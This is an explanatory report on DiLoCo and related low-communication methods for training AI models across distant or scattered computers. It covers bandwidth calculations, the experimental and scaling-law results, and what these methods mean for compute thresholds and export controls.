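# Training AI models across scattered computers, and what it means for compute limits and export controls

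## Why training normally happens in one place

A large AI model is a long list of numbers, called parameters, which computers adjust repeatedly until the model predicts its training data well. The biggest models have hundreds of billions of parameters or more, and adjusting them takes so much arithmetic that developers spread the work over tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. After every adjustment, those chips have to exchange more data than an ordinary internet connection can carry, so developers have normally put them all in one data centre and joined them with very fast links. Over the past few years, researchers have found methods that need far less exchange, of which DiLoCo (Distributed Low-Communication training) is the best known. These methods allow clusters in different cities, or machines owned by strangers, to train one model together. This interests companies that cannot find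 enough electricity at a single site, as well as start-ups and volunteers who want their own models. It also matters to governments, because their rules on AI often assume that big training runs are physically large and easy to see.

### One step of training

Developers measure the size of a training run in FLOP. One FLOP is one arithmetic operation, and FLOP/s is the rate at which a chip or cluster performs them. The largest run known in October 2025, xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, according to figures in *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* from the research institute Epoch AI. Hardware is usually compared with Nvidia's H100 chip, which peaks at roughly 10^15 FLOP/s. An H100-equivalent is that much computing power, whatever chips supply it. Real runs get perhaps 30% of the peak. At that rate, one H100 would need more than 50,000 years to train Grok 4, and finishing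 in 100 days would take nearly 200,000 H100s.

So developers have to divide the work, and the standard way is data-parallel training. Each worker, which is a machine or a cluster acting as one, holds a complete copy of the model. At each step, the system takes a fixed quantity of training text, called a batch, and gives each worker a different slice. The worker runs its slice through its copy of the model, compares the predictions with the real text, and works backwards through the model to calculate how a small change in each parameter would raise or lower the error. The result, called the gradient, is in effect a list of adjustments, one per parameter.

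Then the workers average. If there are N of them with equal slices, and worker *i* has computed the gradient g_i, they all need

g = (g_1 + g_2 + … + g_N) / N

and each one updates its parameters θ by the same rule, θ_new = θ_old − η·g, where η is a small number that sets the size of the step. The gradient for a whole batch is simply the average of the gradients for its equal slices, so the N workers land where one enormous machine would have landed, apart from rounding. All the copies are identical again and the next step can start.

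*Distributed Deep Learning In Open Collaborations* (Diskin, Bukhtiyarov and colleagues, 2021) describes two ways to average gradients. In the older method, every worker sends its gradient to a central machine called the parameter server, whose connection soon becomes the bottleneck. In the other, called all-reduce, the workers split the job equally, and each one collects and averages one portion of the gradient and sends the result to the rest. With either method, each worker sends about one number per parameter and receives about one back at every step.

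That volume depends on the size of the model and hardly at all on how much text the worker has just processed. Bigger batches therefore reduce total communication, because the run needs fewer updates. Diskin and colleagues used very large batches when they trained a language model with 40 volunteers. A bigger batch gives a more accurate gradient, but past the "critical batch size" the extra accuracy helps very little. Epoch AI extrapolates published results to a hypothetical run on 2,000 trillion tokens (word fragments) and gets a critical batch size of about 1.1 billion tokens. At that size, the run would still need about 1.8 million updates.

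### What the links can carry

Bandwidth is how much data a link carries per second, measured in megabits (Mbps), gigabits (Gbps) or terabits (Tbps). Latency is the delay before the first bit arrives. The speeds below for links between chips come from NVIDIA, and those for the rack and the company internet line come from Epoch AI. The rest come from WEKA's *Scaling AI Across Sites* (2026), a vendor's advertisement for a link it helped to build, and from the speed-test results in SpeedOf.Me's *State of Internet Speed H1 2026*.

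| Link | Bandwidth | Source |
|---|---|---|
| One chip to others in its server, H100 generation | 7.2 Tbps, both directions together | NVIDIA |
| One chip to others in its rack, Rubin generation | 28.8 Tbps, both directions together | NVIDIA |
| A 72-chip rack to the rest of the data centre | 28.8 Tbps | Epoch AI |
| Two data centres joined by 83 km of fibre | 136 Tbps | WEKA |
| A company's internet connection | 10 Gbps | Epoch AI |
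| A desktop computer's internet connection | 39 Mbps up, 92 Mbps down | SpeedOf.Me |

The desktop's upload connection is roughly a hundred thousand times slower than the H100's own links. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) includes two calculations by Jaime Sevilla that show how a gap of about that size affects data-parallel training. Both assume a home connection of 60 Mbps and gradients stored at 32 bits per parameter.

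In the first case, the workers are allowed ten minutes for each synchronization. At 60 Mbps, each can transfer 36 gigabits in that time. Half of that is sending and half is receiving, which leaves 18 gigabits for the gradient. At 32 bits per parameter, that is enough for about 600 million parameters. This is a tiny model by current standards, and ten minutes is a very generous limit for a synchronization that has to happen at every step.

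The second calculation uses a real model, DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters. Its Chinese developer trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens in batches of up to 63 million, or about 235,000 updates. For each update, a worker would have to send and receive 2 × 671 billion × 32 bits, or about 43 terabits, which would take about eight days at 60 Mbps. All 235,000 updates would take about 5,000 years, not counting time for the arithmetic.

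Changing these assumptions does not change the conclusion. Storing gradients at 16 bits halves the total time. Using SpeedOf.Me's speeds in place of a flat 60 Mbps makes each update take nine days instead of eight. Even over a 1 Gbps line, which few homes have, the updates would take about 320 years. Latency adds little, since a delay of 35 milliseconds, typical of SpeedOf.Me's desktop tests, comes to a little over two hours across 235,000 updates. The main constraint is bandwidth. Over the 136 Tbps link in the table, all 235,000 exchanges together would take less than a day.

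Slow connections make training uneconomical long before it would take centuries. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) gives the example of a worker that needs four seconds to process its share of a batch. If synchronization adds one second, the chips are idle 20% of the time. If it adds 60 seconds, they do useful work only 6.25% of the time. Synchronizing a model of nine billion parameters over a 10 Gbps company line would take about a minute, so even a well-connected office would waste most of its computing time on a fairly small model.

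Inside a data centre, engineers can hide much of the delay. The backward calculation finishes the model's last layers first, so the chips can send those gradients while still working on the earlier layers. According to *How to Parallelize a Transformer for Training*, a chapter of the online textbook How To Scale Your Model, a cluster's performance depends on this overlap. It works only when sending takes no longer than computing. The slowest link also limits the speed of every worker, since none can begin the next step until the average is complete. Diskin and colleagues found that adding a single low-bandwidth participant to the usual kind of system slows training by orders of magnitude.

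### Two ways of spreading out

Kryś and colleagues criticise policy debates for conflating two alternatives to training in a single data centre. In multi-site training, one organisation trains a model across several of its own data centres. In open training, independent participants train a model together over the internet. Kryś and colleagues call the first "distributed" and the second "decentralised", but usage varies, and Epoch AI's two articles use "decentralized" for both. Kryś and colleagues also define decentralised training more strictly than this report defines open training, requiring that no central body coordinate the run, and they acknowledge that no project had fully met this requirement by 2025. In practice, a start-up usually organises an open run, and other people supply some or all of the machines.

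Limits on electricity supply drive multi-site training. Epoch AI's *Power demands of frontier AI training* projects that the largest runs will draw 4 to 16 gigawatts by 2030. John Ketchum, chief executive of the largest US utility, NextEra, has said that some sites could readily accommodate a one-gigawatt load but that five gigawatts would "take some work". In the United States, requests to connect loads of 200 megawatts or more to the grid take over 55 months to process. Smaller sites in different grid regions are easier to supply, and utilities prefer them because a utility that builds for one giant customer is left with the infrastructure if that customer goes bankrupt.

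Large companies have already started to train models across multiple buildings and sites. Google trained Gemini 2.5 across several nearby data-centre buildings, according to Epoch AI, and in 2025 Nvidia tested the training of a 340-billion-parameter model between two data centres 1,000 km apart. Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* describes a dedicated network that joins the company's Fairwater data centres in different states so that they can train models together. GeekWire's *What is an AI superfactory* reports that Microsoft did this partly to avoid depending on the energy available in one part of the country. *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters* (Shilov, November 2026) describes a market in equipment for such links that includes Google, Cisco and Marvell.

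Training across distant sites does not strictly require a new training method. Epoch AI sketched a 10-gigawatt run spread over 23 sites in the eastern United States, each next to a gas power plant with spare capacity, on a ring of fibre 4,800 km long. The hypothetical model has 72 trillion parameters, so its gradient, at 16 bits per parameter, comes to about 1.15 petabits (a petabit is a thousand terabits). Links of 6 petabits per second would carry the gradient in roughly 190 milliseconds, plus 24 milliseconds for light to travel through the fibre. Each batch takes about five seconds to process, so plain data-parallel training, with an exchange at every step, would lengthen a 100-day run by at most five days. The network would cost around $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the data centres. The design exists only on paper, and each link would need 30 times the capacity of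 a modern transatlantic cable, but the network could cost much more than estimated and still be a small expense next to the data centres.

Epoch AI still expects companies to prefer one big campus wherever they can get the power. Long links add points of failure, and fibre that crosses state lines needs permits from many authorities. Methods that exchange less data would be a convenience for these companies, making multi-site training cheaper and letting it run over greater distances or rented lines.

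Open training has to work over ordinary internet connections, because its participants are strangers who cannot install their own fibre links. They pool their computers partly because they cannot afford to train models alone. Diskin and colleagues observed in 2021 that dedicated clusters were well beyond the budget of most organisations, which left whole lines of research to a few large companies and even fewer universities. The start-ups that have since entered the field also have the more political aim of building models that their contributors own collectively, as a counterweight to the companies that dominate AI.

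Much AI hardware also sits outside the giant sites. Epoch AI put the world's stock of AI chips in late 2025 at about 15.7 million H100-equivalents, while the largest data centres held about 300,000 each, less than 2% of the total. Some of the rest sits idle for long periods. Older chips could also be used, and Epoch AI names their reuse as a key motive for the research that Google DeepMind and Meta have published on these methods.

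### Why the rules have leaned on concentration

Two kinds of government policy regulate AI through computing power. A compute threshold is an amount of training compute, in FLOP, above which a rule applies to a model or its developer. Kryś and colleagues explain that compute roughly tracks what a model can do, so the rule is meant to catch the models most likely to be dangerous. Export controls limit the sale of advanced chips abroad, or foreign companies' access to them. Both policies are easier to enforce when the chips are concentrated, though neither formally depends on where they are. A regulator has to know that a large run is happening before it can apply a threshold to it, and Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* points out that multi-gigawatt data centres are simple to track. Multi-site training changes little here, since the sites are still large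 and a handful of well-known companies own them. Concentration also helps export controls, because a buyer who must assemble tens of thousands of top chips in one place, with the networking gear to match, has to place orders that are hard to hide and fairly easy to block.

Compute thresholds and export controls have both relied on large training runs being concentrated, and the 5,000-year figure supports this by ruling out training on many small, scattered machines. But the figure assumes that the machines exchange data at every step. DiLoCo lets a worker take as many as 500 steps between exchanges, which by the same arithmetic cuts the 5,000 years to ten, and the 320 years on a 1 Gbps line to about eight months. Methods like this might therefore let large training runs be spread across scattered machines.

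## Training locally and synchronizing rarely

Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023) trace DiLoCo to federated averaging, a method for training on mobile phones. Brendan McMahan and colleagues introduced it in 2017 so that a model could learn from private data without the data leaving people's devices. A server sends the current model to the devices. Each device takes several training steps on its own data and sends back its changed copy, and the server averages the copies into a new model. In 2019 Sebastian Stich studied the same procedure, under the name local SGD, simply as a way to communicate less. SGD stands for stochastic gradient descent, the plain update rule described earlier.

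For years local SGD looked unsuitable for large models. Most researchers let workers take at most 20 steps between exchanges. Ortiz and colleagues tried local SGD on a large image-classification task in 2021, found that quality fell with 16 or more workers, and concluded that the method "encounters challenges at scale". Other researchers were improving the averaging step. Reddi and colleagues treated the workers' average change as if it were a gradient and passed it to a second optimizer (a rule that turns gradients into parameter changes). Huo and colleagues used Nesterov momentum as the second optimizer, though only on a small language model with two workers that communicated every 20 steps. In November 2023 Douillard and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, combined Nesterov momentum with a better optimizer on the workers and let them take 500 steps between exchanges.

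### One round of DiLoCo

Training proceeds in rounds. Write θ_t for the shared parameters at the start of round t, and N for the number of workers.

1. Every worker copies θ_t.
2. Worker i takes H local steps on its own share of the data and ends at new parameters θ_t,i. It uses AdamW, the usual optimizer for language models, which keeps running averages of each parameter's gradient and squared gradient and so gives every parameter its own step size.
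3. The worker computes its outer gradient, Δ_i = θ_t − θ_t,i. This points from where the worker ended back to where it started, so subtracting it moves the shared model towards the worker's result.
4. The workers average their outer gradients: Δ_t = (Δ_1 + Δ_2 + … + Δ_N) / N. This is the only moment when they communicate.
5. Every worker applies the same outer update to θ_t, and the next round starts from the result.

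Kallusky and colleagues (2025), in *SNOO*, write out the outer update with Nesterov momentum in two lines:

v_t = μ·v_(t−1) + Δ_t

θ_(t+1) = θ_t − α·(Δ_t + μ·v_t)

Here v is a running total of past outer gradients, starting at zero. The momentum μ sets how slowly the contribution of old rounds decays, and the outer learning rate α scales the step. Douillard and colleagues settled on α = 0.7 and μ = 0.9. With α = 1 and μ = 0, the update reduces to θ_(t+1) = θ_t − Δ_t, which is the average of the workers' parameters, as in federated averaging. The workers never exchange AdamW's running averages. Douillard and colleagues tried synchronizing those as well, but this tripled the data to send and brought no significant improvement.

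Averaging several separately trained networks can work when they start from the same trained parameters. Horoi, Thérien and colleagues (2026), in *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?*, point to a common finding that such networks tend to stay in one low-error region, so a point between them also has low error. But the longer the workers train apart, the less their average resembles what tightly synchronized training would have produced.

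### Why momentum beats plain averaging

Suppose two workers train a model with a single parameter. Worker A's data fit best when the parameter is 80, worker B's when it is 120, and the combined data when it is 100. The parameter starts at 0, and in each round local training moves each worker's copy 2% of the way to that worker's best value.

In the first round, A moves to 1.6 and B to 2.4. Their outer gradients are −1.6 and −2.4, which average −2, so plain averaging would move the shared parameter to 2. With α = 0.7 and μ = 0.9, v is also −2, and the outer update gives 0 − 0.7 × (−2 − 0.9 × 2) = 2.66. In the second round, the average outer gradient is about −1.95, so v is 0.9 × (−2) − 1.95 = −3.75. The parameter rises to 6.4, while plain averaging would have reached only 4.

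| After round | Plain averaging | Outer update with momentum |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 2.7 |
| 2 | 4.0 | 6.4 |
| 5 | 9.6 | 22.2 |
| 10 | 18.3 | 55.6 |
| 18 | 30.5 | 99.7 |
| 28 | 43.2 | 117.4 |

Momentum builds up because successive outer gradients point the same way. If Δ stayed constant, v would grow to Δ/(1 − μ), or ten times Δ, and each round would move the parameter by α/(1 − μ) = 7 times Δ. Khaled, Kale and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Outer Optimizers in Local SGD*, derive the same factor as the effective size of the outer step. The drawback is that v takes time to shrink, so the parameter overshoots 100 before it turns back, as the last row of the table shows.

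Multiplying every average outer gradient by seven, without momentum, would work well for this parameter but not for one that local training brings all the way to its best value in a single round. A sevenfold step would carry that parameter past the target by six times the original distance, and every further round would multiply the error by six again. Momentum settles such a parameter within a few rounds, because its outer gradients change sign and cancel out in v. *Understanding Stability of Outer Nesterov Momentum on Stochastic Pseudo-Gradients* (Sharma, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026) gives the exact stability condition for a simple model without noise. If local training covers a fraction λ of the remaining distance per round, the outer update is stable when α·λ is below 2(1 + μ)/(1 + 2μ). With DiLoCo's settings the limit is 1.36, and α·λ is at most 0.7 for any λ up to 1, so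 the update is stable. Without momentum the limit is 2, so a step of seven is unstable when λ exceeds 0.29.

Experiments on language models support this. Douillard and colleagues found that plain averaging and Adam both performed poorly as outer updates. Without momentum, they tried no outer learning rate above 1, so a larger step might have closed the gap. Horoi and colleagues tuned the step size over a wider range on a 178-million-parameter model. With eight workers, the loss (the model's average prediction error on text it has not seen) was 2.990 without momentum and 2.950 with it, compared with 2.881 for data-parallel training. With 128 workers, momentum made a larger difference, lowering the loss from 3.601 to 3.355.

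Theory explains only part of what works in practice. Khaled and colleagues prove that, without noise, the error bound falls with the square of the number of rounds when the outer update uses Nesterov momentum. The proof assumes plain SGD on the workers and a bowl-shaped (convex) error surface, which real networks do not have. Agarwala (2026), in *High dimensional theory of two-phase optimizers*, also finds that momentum on both levels can speed up training, most of all in the Nesterov form, and that several workers generate more noise than one. Noise limits how much momentum is safe. In the analysis by Sharma and colleagues, raising μ can only reduce the noise that training tolerates, and the number of workers needed to average the noise away can grow exponentially with the number of local steps. One remedy that needs little extra computation is to reset v to zero from time to time. According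 to Topollai, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Outer-Momentum Restarting in High-Dimensional Two-Phase Optimization*, this widens the range of settings under which language-model training stays stable.

### What rare exchanges save

An outer gradient is the same size as an ordinary gradient. For a model with 10 billion parameters, at 16 bits per number, that is 160 gigabits each way, or 320 gigabits per exchange. In a data-parallel run of 100,000 steps, the worker makes 100,000 exchanges and moves 32 petabits in all. With H = 100, it makes 1,000 exchanges and moves 320 terabits, a hundredth as much.

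The line therefore sits idle for 100 steps and then becomes the bottleneck. If a step takes one second and an exchange over a 10 Gbps line takes 32 seconds, a data-parallel worker computes for only 3% of the time and a DiLoCo worker for 76%. Over a 1 Gbps line, the exchange takes more than five minutes, and the DiLoCo worker computes for only 24% of the time. Raising H to 500 would increase this to 61%, but training separately for that many steps could reduce the model's quality.

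### The original experiment

Douillard and colleagues tested DiLoCo on models with 60, 150 and 400 million parameters, training them on C4, a standard collection of web text. In the main experiment, they trained the 150-million-parameter model in the ordinary way for 24,000 steps. Eight workers then continued training from that model for 128 rounds of 500 local steps each. The comparison run used data-parallel training with a batch eight times the normal size, so both runs had the same number of steps and the same compute.

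They reported perplexity, which is roughly how many equally likely candidates the model has for each next token. It is the exponential of the loss, so lowering the loss by 0.01 lowers perplexity by about 1%. DiLoCo reached 15.02 and the data-parallel run 15.30, although DiLoCo communicated 500 times less often. A single worker with the normal batch size, and therefore an eighth of the compute, reached 16.23.

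DiLoCo beat data-parallel training, but the comparison may have favoured it because the team searched for good outer settings and left the ordinary training settings unchanged. Another run used the same compute for eight times as many sequential updates and reached a perplexity of 14.72, compared with DiLoCo's 15.02. DiLoCo therefore saves time and communication but improves the model less per unit of compute than a long sequential run would. Increasing the number of workers to 64, with eight times the compute of the main experiment, improved perplexity only to 14.96.

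DiLoCo tolerated rough conditions well. The perplexity of 15.02 comes from a run in which the team sorted the text into clusters by similarity and gave each worker a different one. When they shuffled the text randomly instead, the model learned faster at first but ended at nearly the same perplexity, 15.08. They also simulated lost messages, with a worker whose outer gradient went missing continuing from its own parameters for another 500 steps. Even when every message had a 50% chance of being lost and the workers had different data, the final perplexity was only 2.1% worse, though perplexity spiked at times during training. Changing the number of workers halfway through, from four to eight or from eight to four, made little difference as long as the total compute was the same. Synchronizing every 1,000 steps instead of every 50 raised perplexity by only 2.9%.

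These models were about a thousandth the size of the leading ones at the time. The experiment also assumed that all workers ran at the same speed, which matters because every worker has to wait for the slowest one before the outer update.

### OpenDiLoCo

The start-up Prime Intellect repeated the experiment in *OpenDiLoCo* (Jaghouar, Ong and Hagemann, 2024) and published its code. It again trained a 150-million-parameter model with eight workers and 500 local steps, but from scratch and with a slightly different architecture. DiLoCo reached a perplexity of 13.73, against 13.68 for standard data-parallel training with the same compute, and caught up only at the very end of the 88,000 steps.

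DiLoCo did less well on their larger model, which had 1.1 billion parameters and was trained with four workers. Data-parallel training reached 10.52, while DiLoCo reached 10.76 with 125 local steps (about 2% worse) and 11.14 with 500 (about 6% worse). Jaghouar and colleagues suggest that the workers synchronized too rarely for the amount of training. The batches were four times larger and the run half as long, so with 500 local steps the workers synchronized only 88 times. They also had reservations about short runs, because extra workers did not speed up early learning as they do in data-parallel training. A run with eight workers that stopped after 44,000 steps did much worse than the data-parallel equivalent, and four workers would have used the compute better.

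They also trained the 1.1-billion-parameter model across four sites, with eight H100s each in Canada, Finland, Texas and Delaware. Links between the sites ran at 127 to 935 Mbps. Each site computed for about 67.5 minutes and then spent five minutes exchanging outer gradients, so communication took only 6.9% of the time. A 127 Mbps link needs about five minutes to send and receive 1.1 billion 16-bit numbers. For a model a hundred times larger, each exchange over that link would have taken more than eight hours, though each training step would also have taken longer.

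### Streaming DiLoCo

Much of the DiLoCo team returned to this problem in January 2025 in *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (Douillard, Donchev and colleagues, 2025). They made three changes to reduce the size of each burst, the time spent waiting, and the total traffic.

To shrink the bursts, the workers synchronize one fragment of the model at a time. Each fragment is a group of three layers with its own schedule. With H = 100 and two fragments, for example, one synchronizes at steps 100, 200 and 300, and the other at steps 150, 250 and 350. Every parameter still gets 100 local steps between exchanges, so the total traffic stays the same, but the workers send only an eighth of a 24-layer model at once.

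To avoid waiting, the workers keep training while a fragment is in transit. By the time the average arrives, each worker has changed its copy of that fragment. The worker applies the outer update to the old shared version and then blends the result with its current copy, for instance by averaging the two. In tests on a 500-million-parameter model, a delay of up to ten steps raised the loss by less than 0.2%. The paper recommends a delay of no more than five steps, because longer delays save little extra time.

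Finally, the workers compress each number in the outer gradient to 4 bits, one for the sign and three for the rough magnitude, but still add the numbers up at 32 bits. The compression did no visible harm, but setting part of the outer gradient to zero did, at least in the simple forms the team tried.

The main test used a model of one billion parameters, two workers and H = 100. Over 250 billion tokens, data-parallel training exchanged 4,418 terabytes and Streaming DiLoCo exchanged 11, about 400 times less. Exchanging data less often reduced the total a hundredfold, and using fewer bits per number reduced it another fourfold. Both runs ended with a loss of 2.45. The paper estimates that over a 1 Gbps link the run would take 1,097 hours with data-parallel training and 8.75 hours with Streaming DiLoCo, including 6.75 hours of computing. With a four-billion-parameter model on a different dataset,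 the two methods' losses were 2.26 and 2.25. When the one-billion-parameter model was trained with four workers instead of two, its loss rose to 2.47, so Streaming DiLoCo matches data-parallel training only with a very small number of workers.

The paper also simulates how much bandwidth each version would need between workers to keep the chips computing 95% of the time, again with H = 100. The table gives the results in Gbps.

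| Method | 1 billion parameters | 10 billion | 100 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data-parallel | 222 | 268 | 391 |
| DiLoCo | 23 | 34 | 49 |
| With fragments | 16 | 13 | 11 |
| With fragments and overlap | 9.1 | 6.2 | 5.2 |
| With fragments, overlap and 4-bit numbers | 2.0 | 1.4 | 1.1 |

In the lower rows, larger models need less bandwidth because each step takes longer (in the simulation, 0.1 seconds for the smallest model and 4.9 for the largest), which leaves more time for sending data. The figures depend heavily on those step times. A worker with more chips finishes its steps sooner and needs a correspondingly faster link.

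Splitting the model into fragments also reduces the memory needed on the chips. Ordinary DiLoCo has to store the old shared parameters and v, which takes about two-thirds more memory than data-parallel training. Streaming DiLoCo needs them for only one fragment at a time, so it can keep the rest in the computer's cheaper main memory. For a 100-billion-parameter model, this reduces the extra memory needed on the chips to about 2%.

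The fragments may also help keep training stable. In *Factored Gossip DiLoCo*, Koneputugodage and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the overlap without fragments, after checking the details with the Streaming DiLoCo team. Training of a 1.5-billion-parameter model broke down after about 900 steps with a five-step delay, and after about 500 with the original paper's settings. Delaying the whole model at once seems much riskier than delaying a few layers.

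### What 2026 research changes

Streaming DiLoCo hides the delay of an exchange only if the exchange finishes within a few steps. On a slow line, spreading the exchange over the whole next round would be better. Kale and colleagues proposed two ways to do this in 2025. In Delayed DiLoCo, the workers apply each averaged outer gradient one round late, and the outdated update hurts learning. In Eager DiLoCo, each worker replaces its own part of the old average with its newest outer gradient. This helps, but each worker then applies a slightly different update, so their copies of the model diverge.

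*LACCO* (Kopyshevskiy, Thérien and colleagues, November 2026) describes a third way. Each worker keeps two versions of the model, a main one and a lookahead one, and trains from them in turn for H steps each. While the workers train from the main version, they exchange the outer gradients from the lookahead version. When the average arrives, they apply it to the main parameters to build a new lookahead version. They then train from this new version while exchanging the outer gradients from the main version, and finally update the main version with the mean of the two averages. The links and the chips are busy at the same time, and all workers hold identical models after every update.

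On a 500-million-parameter model with four workers and 30 local steps per round, LACCO reached a loss of 2.561, compared with 2.557 for ordinary DiLoCo, 2.576 for Eager DiLoCo and 2.675 for Delayed DiLoCo. The time saved depends on the speed of the link. At 0.5 Gbps the exchange took nearly as long as the computing, and LACCO cut a round from 101 seconds to 54. At 5 Gbps it made training only 7% faster. Hiding the exchange can at most double the speed, and the gain is largest when exchange and computing take equally long. LACCO does worse when rounds are long. In tests on a smaller model, it did about as well as DiLoCo at 10 or 15 local steps, but at 75 its loss was 3.103 against DiLoCo's 3.016. Kopyshevskiy and colleagues suspect that the two versions of the model drift too far apart, which matters because the outer gradient from one version helps to update the other. LACCO also doesn't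 address slow or failing workers, a problem that another descendant, Decoupled DiLoCo, is meant to solve.

The length of a round need not be fixed either. *AutoLoCo* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) adjusts H during training by monitoring how far the workers move and how well their outer gradients agree. Steps become smaller late in training, so the workers can safely train for longer between exchanges. The method needed 27% fewer exchanges than DiLoCo for the same quality, a modest saving next to the hundredfold reduction that DiLoCo already provides.

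Other researchers have looked for a better way to combine the workers' results. In July 2026, Horoi and colleagues noted that DiLoCo's averaging closely resembles model merging, which combines the changes from several fine-tuned copies of one model into a single model. They tried five merging methods designed to keep these changes from interfering with each other in place of the plain average, with eight workers, 30 local steps and no momentum. Plain averaging gave a loss of 2.990. TIES and DARE, which discard part of each worker's changes, gave 2.997 and 2.993. TSV-M was clearly worse at 3.160, and Iso-CTS was barely better at 2.986.

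Only Iso-C made a real difference, with 2.929. It starts from the ordinary average, splits the change to each layer's weight matrix into independent directions, each with its own strength, and sets all the strengths to their mean. Most of the benefit comes from weakening the few strongest directions, which suggests they dominate DiLoCo's average more than they should. The correction happens after averaging, so it adds no traffic.

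With momentum added, the team calls the method IsoLoCo. With eight workers, its loss was 2.889, compared with 2.950 for DiLoCo and 2.881 for data-parallel training. With 128 workers, its loss was 9.7% higher than that of data-parallel training, while DiLoCo's was 16.5% higher. The optimizer used on the workers also affects how well their changes combine. In *How Inner Optimizers Shape Replica Scaling*, Belilovsky, Horoi and colleagues (2026) replaced AdamW with optimizers that even out the noise in each worker's changes. With 96 workers, this reduced the loss of quality by up to six percentage points compared with earlier methods.

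So far, IsoLoCo has outperformed DiLoCo mainly with short rounds and small models. Its advantage was 0.061 at 30 local steps per round but only 0.017 at 240, and the largest model tested had one billion parameters. Slow connections call for long rounds, where merging instead of plain averaging made little difference.

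## How the loss of quality depends on scale

Adding workers makes a DiLoCo-trained model worse, even when the total amount of training stays the same. Horoi and colleagues measured the 16.5% penalty for 128 workers on a small model. Whether thousands of scattered machines could train a leading model together depends on how the penalty changes as both the model and the number of workers grow. Researchers have tested only some of the relevant model sizes and worker counts.

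### Why workers drift apart

Because the workers train on different text, their copies of the model differ slightly after the first steps of a round. Each worker then computes its gradients on its own copy, and the differences build up. Averaging the workers' outer gradients keeps the movements they share and cancels out those that conflict. *MuLoCo* (Thérien, Huang and colleagues, 2025) measured the result by taking checkpoints of a 416-million-parameter model from ordinary training and continuing for 30 steps with up to 16 workers. With more workers, the average outer gradient pointed further away from the one that a single worker produced with the same total batch.

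Apart from drift, local training also differs from data-parallel training because AdamW rescales each worker's gradient before the workers average their results. This would be true even if they synchronized after every step. On AdamW's first step, every parameter moves by essentially the same distance, and the gradient determines only the direction. Suppose one worker's gradient for a parameter is 3 and another's is −1. Data-parallel training averages them to 1 and moves the parameter down one unit. If each worker applies AdamW first, one copy moves down a unit and the other moves up a unit, so averaging them leaves the parameter unchanged. AdamW's running averages reduce this effect on later steps but do not remove it.

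Belilovsky and colleagues isolated the effect by averaging the parameters of a 178-million-parameter model after every step. The loss was 2.880 with data-parallel training, 2.932 with eight workers and 3.157 with 64. With 30 local steps, it rose to 2.952 with eight workers and 3.208 with 64. Most of the increase in loss therefore appeared even when the workers could not drift apart. This split is only approximate because the two set-ups used different outer updates.

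The main cause seems to be noise in the workers' gradient estimates. These experiments keep the total batch size fixed, so with 64 workers, each estimates the gradient from a 64th of the batch. Belilovsky and colleagues found that in the noisiest directions, random error outweighed systematic error by more than five to one. With AdamW, the noise is also largest where it does the most harm. With 64 workers, the loss curved 460 to 730 times more sharply along the noisiest direction than along a random one, so even small errors there were harmful. For the two optimizers that lost the least quality with many workers, the ratio was about 5 or less.

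Poor optimizer settings further reduce quality. AdamW's running averages cover a fixed number of steps, so they draw on less text when each worker's batch is smaller. Averaging squared gradients over more steps lowered the loss of a 512-million-parameter model with 64 workers by about 1.2%. Earlier studies, including the largest study of how DiLoCo scales, had not made this adjustment.

### The scaling-law study

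A scaling law is a formula that predicts a model's loss from its size, training data or compute. Researchers fit the formula to many small, cheap runs and use it to forecast an expensive one, as *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) explains. Charles, Teston and colleagues at Google fitted such laws to DiLoCo in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (2025).

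The researchers trained models of seven sizes, from 35 million to 2.4 billion parameters, with data-parallel training and with DiLoCo on one, two, four and eight workers. Every model got 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for making the best use of a fixed compute budget, and the DiLoCo workers took 30 local steps per round. For each combination, the researchers searched for the best learning rate, batch size and outer learning rate. They then used scaling laws fitted to these results to choose settings for models with 4 and 10 billion parameters, which they trained with up to four workers.

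The table shows the data-parallel loss for most of these sizes and how far DiLoCo's loss was above or below it, calculated from the published losses. At each size, both methods processed the same number of tokens, so they used the same compute.

| Parameters | Data-parallel loss | 1 worker | 2 workers | 4 workers | 8 workers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | 3.485 | −0.1% | +0.7% | +2.0% | +3.9% |
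| 180 million | 2.950 | −0.2% | +0.2% | +1.1% | +2.3% |
| 550 million | 2.653 | −0.3% | +0.2% | +0.8% | +1.7% |
| 1.3 billion | 2.460 | −0.4% | +0.2% | +0.5% | +1.3% |
| 2.4 billion | 2.326 | −0.4% | −0.1% | +0.3% | +1.1% |
| 4 billion | 2.224 | −0.2% | −0.2% | +0.3% | not tested |
| 10 billion | 2.090 | −0.2% | −0.2% | +0.3% | not tested |

With one worker, DiLoCo is data-parallel training with an extra momentum update every 30 steps. It saves no communication, but it beat plain data-parallel training at every model size tested, so the extra update is useful in itself. With more workers, training separately reduces quality. The benefit of the extra update made up for this with two workers at 2.4 billion parameters and above. With eight workers, the penalty relative to data-parallel training fell from 3.9% to 1.1% at the largest size tested.

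The fitted law for data-parallel training is L = 18.129 × P^−0.0953, where L is the loss and P is the number of parameters. For eight workers, it is L = 21.051 × P^−0.1018. The eight-worker curve starts higher but falls faster, and the two cross at roughly 10 billion parameters. If the laws held, models larger than that would have a lower loss when trained with eight separate workers than with data-parallel training.

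The actual runs give reason to doubt that they hold so far out. By the same calculation, four workers should overtake data-parallel training at around 4 billion parameters and be slightly ahead at 10 billion. In the runs, they were behind at both sizes, and their penalty had stopped shrinking: 0.26% at 2.4 billion parameters, 0.27% at 4 billion and 0.29% at 10 billion. The trend may level off, or the settings may have been imperfect, since the team did not tune the two largest models directly. Predicting the settings in a different way changed the loss of the 10-billion-parameter model with one worker from 2.086 to 2.103. This 0.8% difference is larger than any of the gaps in the bottom two rows.

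Charles and colleagues also fitted a single law to all the DiLoCo runs. With N workers, it is

L = 19.226 × P^−0.0985 × N^0.0116

In this formula, each doubling of the number of workers, N, raises the loss by about 0.8%, whatever the model's size. A more flexible formula, in which the number of workers changes how quickly loss falls with model size, better predicted the held-out results at 2.4 billion parameters. This supports the idea that the penalty depends on model size, though the flexible formula has no theoretical basis.

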